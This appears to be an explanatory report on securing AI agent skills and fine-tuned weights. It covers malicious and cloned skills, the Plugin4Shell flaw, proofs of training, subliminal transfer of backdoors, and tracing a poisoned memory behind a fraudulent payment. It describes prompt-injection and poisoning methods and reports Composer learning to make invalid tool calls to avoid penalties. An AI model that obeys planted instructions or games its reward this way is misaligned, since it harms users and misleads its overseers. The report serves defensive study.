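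*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the case from AIR's report and traces left on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Hoppe argues that every instruction in the file would be normal in an honest skill for a new product, and that only the address was wrong. A reviewer who didn't know Google's real address would have seen nothing suspicious. The file was still publicly available in September.

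By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR also says that every scanner it tried marked the skill as safe. Those scanners included tools from Cisco and NVIDIA, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). The changed page did no damage and collected only the user's email address.

The scan results were accurate for the folder, but the agent followed instructions from both the folder and the page. A record that listed only the folder would have left out the page, which was the source that mattered. SiliconANGLE reported that AIR's researchers later counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installs, that took instructions from unverified outside sources.

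Such a change may not involve the skill's author. In September, the security company Manifold Security found that 349 skills cited placeholder domains (stand-in web addresses used in examples) that had begun redirecting some visitors to scams. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the same domains appeared in about 359,000 files on GitHub.

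### The familiar name

In August 2026, Zenity Labs, another security company, reported that attackers had copied existing skills on skills.sh and given the copies names similar to the originals. The copies were harmless at first. After they had gathered many installs, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords, keys and other credentials (TechRadar, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*).

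Zenity reported more than 1.7 million installs across one family of these skills. That figure doesn't measure unique users, so the number of victims is unknown. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

Users here relied on a name to identify the author. The install count made matters worse, because it had built up while the skill was harmless and then carried over to the malicious version. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but each user had to find and delete any copies already on their machine by hand.

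### The pin that the agent didn't check

Pinning, a common protection against later changes, ties an installation to one exact version. Marketplaces for coding agents pin plugins, which are installable bundles that can contain skills. The marketplace records the hash of a reviewed commit (a saved state of all the files in a code repository), and the agent is supposed to install only that commit.

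In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed pinned plugins. These coding agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that the files they received matched its hash. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different files, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. The marketplace's record was correct throughout, so no marketplace could fix the problem, and the agent had to check the files itself.

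Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, which meant that an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without any action by the user. AIR built working demonstrations in May and reported the flaw in June. Trent lists how each company had responded by the time of disclosure:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
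| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix for the program users run |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product and pointed users to its successor, Antigravity |

### What each remedy would have stopped

Hashing the whole folder protects more than hashing SKILL.md alone, since an attacker could leave the instructions unchanged and alter a script. The software lists every file path in a fixed order with that file's hash, then hashes the list. Changing, adding or renaming any file changes the final hash. The check only works if the software computes this hash from the files it received and compares it with the expected one, a step missing in Plugin4Shell.

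A lockfile records the exact version of everything a project has installed, usually with hashes, so that later installations get the same files. In October 2026, the JavaScript package manager vlt added lockfile versioning for skills that arrive inside code packages (Gooding, 2026, *vlt 1.5.0 Adds Agent Skills Management*). vlt also filters out packages that the security company Socket has identified as malicious. A lockfile would have kept users of a cloned skill on the harmless version until they chose to update, but it would also have preserved a version that was malicious from the start.

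The attackers in Zenity's case could have signed their copies with their own keys, so author signatures would have exposed them only if the user's software had compared those keys with the original author's. Author signatures don't help against the other two attacks, because AIR would have signed its own skill and a malicious repository owner could sign the replaced plugin. A reviewer's signature over the folder's hash is more useful against Plugin4Shell, since the repository owner can't produce that signature for new files.

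Content outside the skill's folder needs a separate rule. The registry can forbid skills from taking instructions from web pages, or require authors to copy the pages into the folder, where the folder's hash covers them. Or the skill can store a hash of each page, and the agent can refuse a page that has changed. Any of these would have stopped the June demonstration, but they make legitimate skills harder to maintain, because the author must publish a new version whenever the documentation changes.

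| Remedy | AIR's changed page | Zenity's cloned skills | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked hash of the whole folder | No, the folder stayed the same | Blocks the later malicious version, if the user pinned the earlier one | Yes |
| Lockfile | No | Delays the malicious version until the user updates | Only if the agent also checks the files |
| Author's signature | No | Only if software knows the real author's key | No, if the attacker owns the repository |
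| Log of published versions | No | Shows when the content changed | Shows that nobody published the installed files, if someone compares them |
| Ban or hash on outside content | Yes | No, the theft instructions were in the skill | No |
| Record of dependencies | Shows that the skill relies on an outside page | Finds installed copies that need removing | Finds the affected plugins |

A dependency record lists the packages, other skills and outside addresses that a skill relies on, and where a company has installed it. It shortens the clean-up after these attacks but does not block them. After Zenity's report, a company with such a record could have searched one list instead of every employee's machine.

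### Who signs or checks skills now

Since the format has no signature field, each registry or product has to add its own checks, and they establish different things.

| Service | What it provides | What this tells a user |
|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | Installation by GitHub account and repository, with "Official" and "Audits" sections | Which account hosts the skill and what reviewers reported |
| Tessl | A version identifier, a security rating and, where someone has run tests, an impact score | Which version the ratings apply to |
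| NVIDIA | A signing process that includes an evaluation of the skill | That NVIDIA signed a skill after testing it |
| vlt | A lockfile and a filter for known malicious packages | That a project is using the version it recorded |
| enclawed | Signatures checked when the agent starts | That a trusted key signed the files |

The entries for the two registries come from their own pages, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* and Tessl's *vercel plugin*. An account name is weaker evidence than a signature because anyone who takes over the account can publish under it. An audit or rating applies only to the files the auditor saw.

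Companies can track the origin of skills themselves before registries agree on a method. Trent's *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (2026) recommends keeping approved skills in the company's own repository, reviewing every change, installing from a specific commit, tag or digest, and recording the hash in an inventory. A commit or digest is safer than a tag because a repository owner can move a tag to different files.

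### Keeping signed and verified apart

A valid signature does not show that a skill does only what its description promises. Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that software should treat every skill as untrusted code until a separate process has verified its behaviour. Metere implemented this idea in software called enclawed.

In this scheme, each skill has a signed manifest with a security classification, a list of capabilities, the signer, a version number and a verification level. The capabilities are actions such as reading certain files, contacting a named website or making a payment. The verification level determines which irreversible actions, such as sending an email, a person must approve.

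| Level | Basis | Treatment of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | The operator's approval process decides on each one |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches for its capability list | Software approves actions on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial tests | As above, with a continuing check of the audit log |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof covers the skill's behaviour | As for tested skills |

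Metere's reason for having levels is that people who must approve every action soon stop reading the requests. Verification reduces the number of requests, so people can pay attention to the rest.

Before a session begins, the software goes through seven steps, and it doesn't load the skill if any of them fails. It parses the manifest, looks up the signer among the keys the operator trusts, and checks the signature over the manifest and all the content. It then checks that the signer is cleared for the skill, that the user is too, and that the signer has authority to claim the stated verification level. Finally, it registers the skill's capabilities. A cloned skill would fail at the lookup unless the operator had trusted the attacker's key. AIR's skill would have had to declare the address it contacted, though a reviewer could still have mistaken that address for Google's.

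In the adversarial tests, every observable effect of the agent's run must match an approved and executed action in the audit log, and every such log entry must match an effect. This would catch a file that the agent deleted without approval, or a logged payment that never happened. The Harlow payments would pass, since the agent made and logged every one.

The capability list might not stop them either. Metere's minimal vocabulary describes a payment by its currency and amount but not its recipient, so an operator would have to add that. The paper is also inconsistent about capabilities that a skill didn't declare. In one passage they are denied outright, but in another they go through the normal approval process. Metere outlines the adversarial tests but reports no results, and describes the formal level as an aspiration.

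### Certifying that a skill helps

Some registries now test whether a skill improves an agent's work before they list or sign it. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) collects results that show why this is needed. On one benchmark, skills that people selected raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skill. On another benchmark, 92 of 98 skills had no significant effect.

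Chettupalli and Dingari propose an exam in which an agent attempts each task with and without the skill. The skill's author must not know the tasks in advance, and the examiner must not be able to choose them to suit the skill. So the registry first logs the skill's hash, and the examiner then logs a commitment to a secret number and to the exam's rules. The tasks are generated from that secret and a public random number that didn't exist when the examiner made the commitment. Afterwards the examiner reveals the secret, and anyone can regenerate the tasks and recompute the decision from the published transcripts. The method doesn't stop an examiner from leaking the secret to the skill's author.

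The decision works like a series of bets that the skill helps. Let *D* be the score with the skill minus the score without it, so that on a pass-or-fail task it is 1, 0 or −1. In the simplest version the bettor starts with 1 unit, and each task multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λD/2

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 1/2, a task where the skill turns failure into success multiplies the wealth by 1.25, and a task where it does the reverse multiplies it by 0.75. The registry admits the skill if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate it will accept. At 5%, the target is 20, which takes 14 improvements in a row.

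A useless skill gives the bettor no advantage, so the bettor's wealth doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. That limit holds even if the examiner checks the result after every task and stops at the most favorable one. An ordinary t-test repeated after every task admitted useless skills 20% to 34.5% of the time.

Repeated submission defeats even a valid exam. An author can make a small edit to a useless skill and try again until it gets through. With 20 attempts, this worked 42.4% of the time when each exam had its own 5% limit. Chettupalli and Dingari instead give all versions of a skill one shared error budget, which reduced the figure to 2.4%. An invented schedule that halves the allowance each time shows the effect:

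| Attempt | Error allowed | Wealth needed | Improvements in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 160 | 23 |

The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many times the author tries, provided the registry recognises each attempt as a version of the same skill. An author who resubmitted under a new name and account would get another 5%, although a separate limit on false admissions across the whole registry would still apply.

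In tests with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both skills that the researchers had written to help passed the exam, as did all three published skills in one set of tasks. Skills with wrong instructions and a skill containing leaked answers failed. Each study cost less than $10. However, certification needs more evidence than current benchmarks collect. The researchers estimate that certifying the median helpful skill takes 56 hidden tasks, or 135 with the registry-wide limit, while the benchmark they analysed had 18 per skill.

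This kind of certificate applies to one version of a skill, used by one agent as it ran during the exam, and the exam measures only usefulness. A cloned skill could earn a certificate while it was still a faithful copy of a useful skill, and AIR's skill could earn one if the examiner ran the tasks before AIR changed the page. The registry would need to withdraw the clone's certificate when the clone's hash changed, but AIR's change to the page would leave its skill's hash the same.

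## What can be recorded and proved about how weights were fine-tuned?

A reviewer can at least read the files of a downloaded skill, but an outsider who wants to know where fine-tuned weights came from needs a record of the training run and evidence that the run happened as described.

### What a training record needs

For someone else to repeat a fine-tuning run, the record must specify the starting weights, every training example, the program and every random choice. The table applies this to the Harlow case, in which the company trained a LoRA adapter on three payment traces. A *commitment* is a short value, such as a Merkle root, that fixes the data without revealing them.

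| Entry | In the Harlow case | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and hash of the weights | Which backdoors the adapter may have inherited |
| Dataset commitment | Merkle root over examples 1–3 | Evidence that nobody swapped an example later |
| Link from example to trace | Examples 1–3 come from payment traces 1–3, with a hash of each | The path back to the summary and the vendor document |
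| Data generator | The agent's model, its version and its full prompt | Traits that the generator passed on |
| Code and settings | Version of the training script, libraries, LoRA rank, learning rate | The means to repeat the run |
| Random seeds | One for the adapter's starting values, one for shuffling | The same |
| Batch order | Examples 2, 3, 1 | Which example came between two checkpoints |
| Checkpoints | Hash of the adapter after each step | The point at which a behaviour appeared |
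| Result | Hash of the final adapter | Whether the company deployed the adapter it trained |

The base model's name isn't enough, because a developer can release new weights under an old name. An adapter also does nothing by itself. For each weight matrix W₀ that it modifies, training produces two thin matrices, A and B, and the deployed model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where *r*, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices and α is a scaling constant. The same adapter gives a different model on a different base, so the record has to pair the two hashes.

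The link from a training example to the trace it came from is easy to lose, because a formatting script cuts each trace into prompts and answers, drops failed attempts and removes names. If the script writes the trace's hash next to each example, and the Merkle leaf covers both, nobody can later change the link without changing the Merkle root.

Even with a complete record, repeating a training run rarely reproduces the final hash. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and the small rounding differences grow as training continues. The repeated run then produces slightly different weights, which have an entirely different hash.

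### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, trains its model Composer on what its users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns users' responses into reward scores. It then adjusts all the model's weights to favour high-scoring behaviour (reinforcement learning), tests the new version and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so two sessions on the same day may use different weights under the same product name.

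A mistake by Cursor shows why a training record should also cover the examples that a filter removed. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty when the example was discarded. A list of the examples used in training would have omitted those calls.

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may train on a customer's prompts, code and editor actions only when Privacy Mode is off. A file that an attacker has planted in the project of a user who has Privacy Mode off could therefore influence a session used for training.

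When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, its announcement did not mention a base model. According to VentureBeat, a developer intercepted a request from the product within hours and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving out the base model was a mistake, and Moonshot confirmed the link in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

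Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, as the parent model. It describes three phases of training: more pretraining on mostly code, a short phase of supervised examples, then reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. The rule for choosing users is also public. Cursor may keep a more detailed record internally, but the post by Jackson and colleagues gives no hash of any dataset or checkpoint. A user can't learn from the post which version handled a session, or which versions that session helped to train.

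### Why the record must name the model that wrote the data

Jackson and colleagues try to train each version of a model on data generated by that version, because older data makes the training less reliable. Other companies train a small model on the output of a larger one. In both cases, a model can pass on a trait through data that contains no sign of it.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, initially a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction.

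The student picks up the preference anyway. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as which animal it liked best. After training on lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4%. A reviewer could read all 10,000 lists without finding anything about wolves.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must share the same starting weights, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) recount in *Homeopathic Learning*. The generator's name is therefore useful because it lets an investigator check whether the teacher and student share a base, and then test the teacher for unwanted behaviour. The data alone would give the investigator no reason to run these checks.

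Several experiments extend the effect to traits that matter more than a favourite animal:

- In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher with a preference for one unsafe action carried out safe tasks that didn't call for it. Keyword filters cleaned the traces, and the student still acquired the preference.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor and of a tendency to cheat in an agent task, though the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up.
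- In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student never trained on the other model's text. That model only scored the student's answers, and its preference passed through the scores.

A record of reinforcement learning therefore has to name the judge as well as the model that wrote the answers.

However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and that it was weak or absent when the adapter's rank was very low or very high. They didn't find it in Llama 3.1. When they removed the system prompt used in training (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the wolf rate dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%.

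That is limited reassurance for a company like the one in the Harlow case, which trains an adapter and probably uses the same system prompt in training and deployment. The teacher's trait in these experiments came from an instruction in its prompt. A poisoned memory is also text in the prompt, so it might pass on a trait in the same way. The experiments didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to record the generator's whole prompt as well as its name.

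Clarke and colleagues found another problem with checking datasets one at a time. Their teacher model wrote number lists for a user called Michael while instructed to answer in German. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and none that didn't.

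Their explanation is that the model can't learn from the poisoned lists alone whether German goes with the task or with the name. The ordinary lists show that it doesn't go with the task. In the same way, thousands of correct payments to other suppliers could teach a model that the odd account number belongs only with Harlow's name. The dataset commitment should cover the whole mix, and a company should test the model trained on that mix, since testing each source separately could miss the backdoor.

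### Signed weights and bills of materials

A company that keeps this record may also want to convince a customer or regulator that it is accurate. The simplest evidence is a signature over the finished weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. It signs a list of hashes covering every file in the model's folder. The signer can use their own key or Sigstore, a free service that ties a short-lived key to a login, such as an email account, and records the signature in a public log.

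As with a signed skill, this would show who released the adapter in the Harlow case, but not how the company made it.

A bill of materials adds a description of what went into a model. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for listing software components, now cover AI. SPDX 3.0 has fields for a model's training, settings and limitations, and can link the model to its datasets. CycloneDX can list a model's datasets and the models it was derived from. A bill of materials for Composer 2 would have had an obvious place to list Kimi K2.5.

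The publisher fills in these fields, though, and a signature on the list proves only who filled them in. Cursor left the ancestor's name out of its announcement and could just as easily have left the ancestor field blank. To verify the list's contents, an outsider needs evidence that the listed ingredients produce the listed weights.

### Repeating part of the run

The direct way to get that evidence is to train the model again, but a full repeat takes as much computation as the original. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes a check that takes less. The trainer saves regular checkpoints, along with the settings and the examples used between them. A verifier picks a few of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training from the start of each one, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier can't require an exact match because rounding differs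 between runs.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed how someone who had stolen a model could exploit that tolerance to invent a training history for it. The forger makes up a series of checkpoints that ends at the stolen weights, then adjusts fake training examples until each short repeat of the training lands within the tolerance. This took less work than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), which Jia co-wrote, described forgeries that took even less work and succeeded under a wider range of verification settings.

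Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer must commit to the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient training history afterwards. A model also briefly fits the examples it has just trained on unusually well, so the verifier checks for this effect on the examples that supposedly came just before a checkpoint. If the effect is missing, the history is suspect. These tests detected all the forgeries known at the time.

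Both methods require the verifier to see training data, which may contain customers' invoices or private code. They also check only a sample of the run, so a small change in a part that nobody reruns may go undetected.

Trusted hardware can sign a statement about the program it runs, so the verifier doesn't need to see the data. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that a statement about the code doesn't prove which data the program used. The program would also have to hash its inputs and outputs and include the hashes in the statement. When they ran the part of their system that selects and logs examples on such hardware, training took 3% to 6% longer.

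### Proving each update

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs or having to trust the trainer or a chip. To make one, the trainer's software expresses the computation as a large system of equations and proves that it has numbers that satisfy them. Making the proof takes far more computing than the original computation. *VeriLoRA* (August 2025) applied this method to LoRA fine-tuning and tested it on models such as LLaMA-2.

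Akgül and colleagues published their protocol two months later. It has five stages:

1. **Commit.** Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the base model, a Merkle root over the dataset and the hash of a manifest. Each leaf of the tree covers an example's prompt, its answer, and metadata such as its source and licence. The manifest fixes the settings and can limit how many examples of each kind the trainer may use.
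2. **Sample.** The software draws each batch. With a public seed, anyone can work out which examples it drew. In private mode, the trainer proves that the examples belong to the committed dataset without revealing which they are.
3. **Prove the update.** For each step, the trainer proves that the batch was allowed, that the change to the adapter follows from the declared method and that the base model's own weights stayed the same.
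4. **Aggregate.** The software folds the proofs of single steps into one proof for each pass through the data, then folds those into one proof for the run.
5. **Verify.** The customer checks the final proof against the three published values and the hash of the finished model.

A chain of hashes keeps the steps in order. If *hₜ* is the hash after step *t*, the next one is

hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

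where H is the hash function, ‖ joins values together, Δₜ is the change to the adapter, ηₜ is the learning rate and metaₜ identifies the batch and the step. A trainer who skips a step, repeats one or changes the learning rate gets a different chain.

Two simplifications reduce the computation needed for the proofs. First, the protocol proves updates only to the adapter. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, but the adapter's two thin matrices at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or 1 in 256. Second, the proof system works with whole numbers, so the software multiplies each value by a fixed scale and rounds it. At a scale of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, the value 0.1 becomes 1,638, which stands for about 0.09998. The verifier accepts errors up to a declared limit. Tightening that limit slows the proofs but reduces how far a dishonest trainer can deviate from the correct update without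 being detected.

Akgül and colleagues trained on 2,048-token sequences with a server that had up to four graphics processors.

| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Increase in perplexity (error in predicting text) | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The proofs themselves are small and quick to check:

| Proof | Size | Time to check on a laptop |
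|---|---|---|
| One step | 220 KB | 7.6 milliseconds |
| 10,000 steps | 2.6 MB | 132 milliseconds |
| Whole run | 4.1 MB | 181 milliseconds |

The trainer does nearly all the work. At rank 8, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours, and folding the proofs together took another 8.7 minutes. Doubling the sequence length raised the time per step to 40 seconds. Private sampling added about 6%. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate or another setting partway through, the proof failed, as it should.

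These figures call for caution. The paper's step counts don't match, because 200,000 examples in batches of 64 take 3,125 steps for one pass, but its proof for one pass covers 10,000. The paper also doesn't name the base model or give its size, which largely determines proving time. zkLLM, an earlier system, took 620 seconds to prove a single output of a language model, according to a table in Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday's *ZKPROV* (2025). A training step involves more computation than an output, so 17 seconds would be a large advance, or a sign of a much smaller model.

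### Proving less, more cheaply

ZKPROV, from June 2025, deliberately avoids proving the training steps. An authority such as a hospital signs a dataset's description, which includes the root of a hash tree over the data. The provider fine-tunes a model on the data, then subtracts the base weights from the new ones, layer by layer, to get a list of differences, ΔW.

For each layer, the software also derives a list of random-looking numbers, *v*, from secret values tied to the signed description. It multiplies *v* and ΔW entry by entry and adds the results to get a fingerprint, B. For example, if ΔW is (2, −1, 3) and *v* is (4, 5, 1), then B = 8 − 5 + 3 = 6. With each answer to a user, the provider proves four things: that the authority signed the description, that B was computed correctly, that ΔW is the new weights minus the base weights, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer.

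None of the four checks shows that the dataset produced ΔW. A provider could hold the signed hospital data, train on something else and get differences of (1, 1, 0). The fingerprint would then be 4 + 5 + 0 = 9, so the provider would commit to 9 instead of 6, and all four checks would pass. Namazi and colleagues say that a valid proof implies that the authorised data influenced the model, but their security argument covers forged signatures, wrong fingerprints, wrong subtractions and mismatched questions, not a provider who trains on other data.

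| | Verifiable Fine-Tuning | ZKPROV |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Not named | Llama-3.1-8B |
| What the proof shows about the data | Every batch came from the committed dataset | An authority signed the dataset's description |
| What it shows about the training | Every update followed the declared method | The differences equal the new weights minus the old |
| Time to make a proof | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step | 1.45 or 122 seconds per answer |
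| Time to check it | 0.18 seconds for the run | 1.06 or 1.5 seconds per answer |

The ZKPROV paper reports both pairs of times but doesn't explain the gap between them. The shorter times come from its own benchmark for 32 layers, and the longer ones from a comparison with other systems. The method is still useful for catching an honest provider's mistakes, such as fine-tuning on a dataset that the hospital never approved. A customer who suspects the provider of lying needs a proof of the training itself.

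### A valid proof over poisoned data

The company in the Harlow case could follow the stronger protocol perfectly by committing to the three payment examples, training exactly as its manifest declared, and publishing a proof that any customer could check in a fifth of a second. The committed data would include the account ending 4471, and the proof would show that the company had trained the model on it correctly.

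The company could use the manifest's limits to exclude untrusted examples by writing each example's trust label into the metadata and setting the limit for untrusted ones to zero. The proof would then guarantee that the training used no example labelled untrusted. But if laundering had removed the untrusted label from the summary, the payment traces would have inherited its clean label.

The proof also starts from the base model's hash, so it can't rule out a backdoor inherited from that model. It doesn't limit how many times the company trains either, so a dishonest company could run the protocol with 20 seeds and publish only the model that suits it. Customers who use the model over the internet can't see the weights, so they have to trust that the company is running the ones the proof covers.

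### Finding the parent when there is no record

If a developer doesn't publish which base model it fine-tuned, similarities in behaviour or weights between the two models may still identify the base. These similarities are harder to remove than a name. Composer 2's base model was identified from a label in network traffic, which Cursor could have prevented by renaming the model.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another by comparing their outputs. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. Because any two good models agree on many tokens, the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often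 than with the unrelated models, the tester concludes that one derives from the other.

They tried this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Precision was 90% to 95%, so 5 to 10 of every 100 models the tester flagged were false alarms. Recall was 80% to 90%, so the tester missed 10 to 20 of every 100 true descendants. The largest model has less than 0.5% as many parameters as Kimi K2.5, and the results may not carry over to models of that size.

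An investigator who has both models' weights can better test whether the models share an origin. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Two models trained from separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test measures how well the two models' units line up, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one model and measures again. If the original order lines up better than nearly every shuffle, the models share an origin. Among 210 pairs of open models, the test identified every related pair, including pairs in which one model had been trained much further.

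Akgül and colleagues consider behavioural tests weaker than a cryptographic proof, because they can make it plausible that a model has a particular parent but can't prove it. Neither kind of test identifies the training data. If researchers found a backdoor in a widely used base model, a company could use these tests to check which of its suppliers' models descend from it. The same tests would point to the Harlow model's base but not to the three payment traces.

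## After an agent misbehaves, can the responsible memory or skill be found?

Memories and skills are easier to test than fine-tuned weights because they reach the model as text in its prompt. An investigator can remove one, rerun the agent and see whether it still misbehaves.

### From the bad payment back to the document

Suppose Harlow Paper complains that it has received no money since March. The company examines payment 5, which the agent made after loading the payment skill. The investigator determines what the agent did, lists what was in its prompt, estimates which item caused the action, and traces that item back to its source.

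| Question | Answer in the Harlow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It sent payment 5 to the account ending 4471 | Record |
| What was in the prompt? | A clerk's request, an invoice, the payment skill and two unrelated memories | Record |
| Which item led to that account? | The payment skill | Attribution |
| What did the skill come from? | Payment traces 1–3 | Record |
| Which item in those traces led to that account? | The summary | Attribution |
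| What did the summary come from? | The intake trace, in which the agent read two documents | Record |
| Which document supplied the account? | The vendor document | Attribution |

The investigator needs attribution whenever the record lists more than one possible cause, which happens three times here. Searching the text for "4471" would identify the cause each time. That search would not help if the poison were advice, such as skipping the check on new suppliers, and the agent had reworded it at every step. If the framework hadn't logged what it put into the prompt, the investigator would also have to rerun the memory search, and the results might differ from the original ones.

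In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it, because a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The invoice supports paying Harlow, but it doesn't explain why the money went to the wrong account.

### Removing one item at a time

The simplest estimate is a removal test, also called leave-one-out. The score of item *i* is

score(i) = P(bad action | whole prompt) − P(bad action | prompt without i)

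If the agent makes the bad transfer in 90% of runs with the skill and 10% without it, the skill scores 0.8. The reruns need a simulated bank because real transfers would send the attacker more money.

Removal tests can fail when two items are responsible. Suppose the prompt contains two memories, A and B. In one case, A is the Harlow summary and B is a note about an earlier payment to the same account, and either alone is enough to cause the bad transfer. In the other case, A is an instruction to use each supplier's newest bank details and B lists the account ending 4471 as Harlow's newest, so the transfer happens only if both are present. The numbers are invented.

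| | Either memory is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of bad transfer with neither | 0 | 0 |
| With only A, or only B | 0.9 | 0 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Removal score of each | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Score of each when tested alone | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45 | (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 |

Neither memory appears responsible under the removal test in the first case, or when each is tested alone in the second. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids both mistakes by averaging the effect of adding an item over every order in which the items could be added. Here, A comes first in one order and second in the other.

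However, the Shapley values are the same in both cases, so they don't show how many memories to delete. The company must delete both memories in the first case, but deleting either one is enough in the second. A removal test on the items with high Shapley values would tell the two cases apart.

When later sessions copy poisoned content into new entries, a prompt can contain two memories that are each enough to cause the misbehavior. Yang and colleagues point out that the original is then no longer the only source to trace. The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of items. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually samples a few orders at random.

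### Searching a long prompt

A prompt may contain hundreds of passages, so *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by scoring them in groups. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring, splits each of those in half and repeats. After six rounds of at most ten groups each, five single passages remain.

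TracLLM runs this search with each of the three scores in the table above and keeps each passage's highest score. For Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of a passage's effects. A passage that matters only in combination with others has no effect in many of the orders, and including those zeros would lower its average.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores passages by the model's attention weights and reports two problems with averaging these weights over a passage. Most of the useful signal is in a few tokens (words or parts of words), often punctuation. Also, when several passages call for the same output, the model's attention spreads across them, so each one looks less important.

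AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often.

The researchers compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, usually with five planted texts per question. They hid instructions in long documents in one set of tests and added false documents to a searchable store in the other. Each method had to name five passages, and precision is the share of those that were malicious. The ranges cover three datasets.

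| Method | Precision, hidden instructions | Seconds per case | Precision, false documents | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.74–0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

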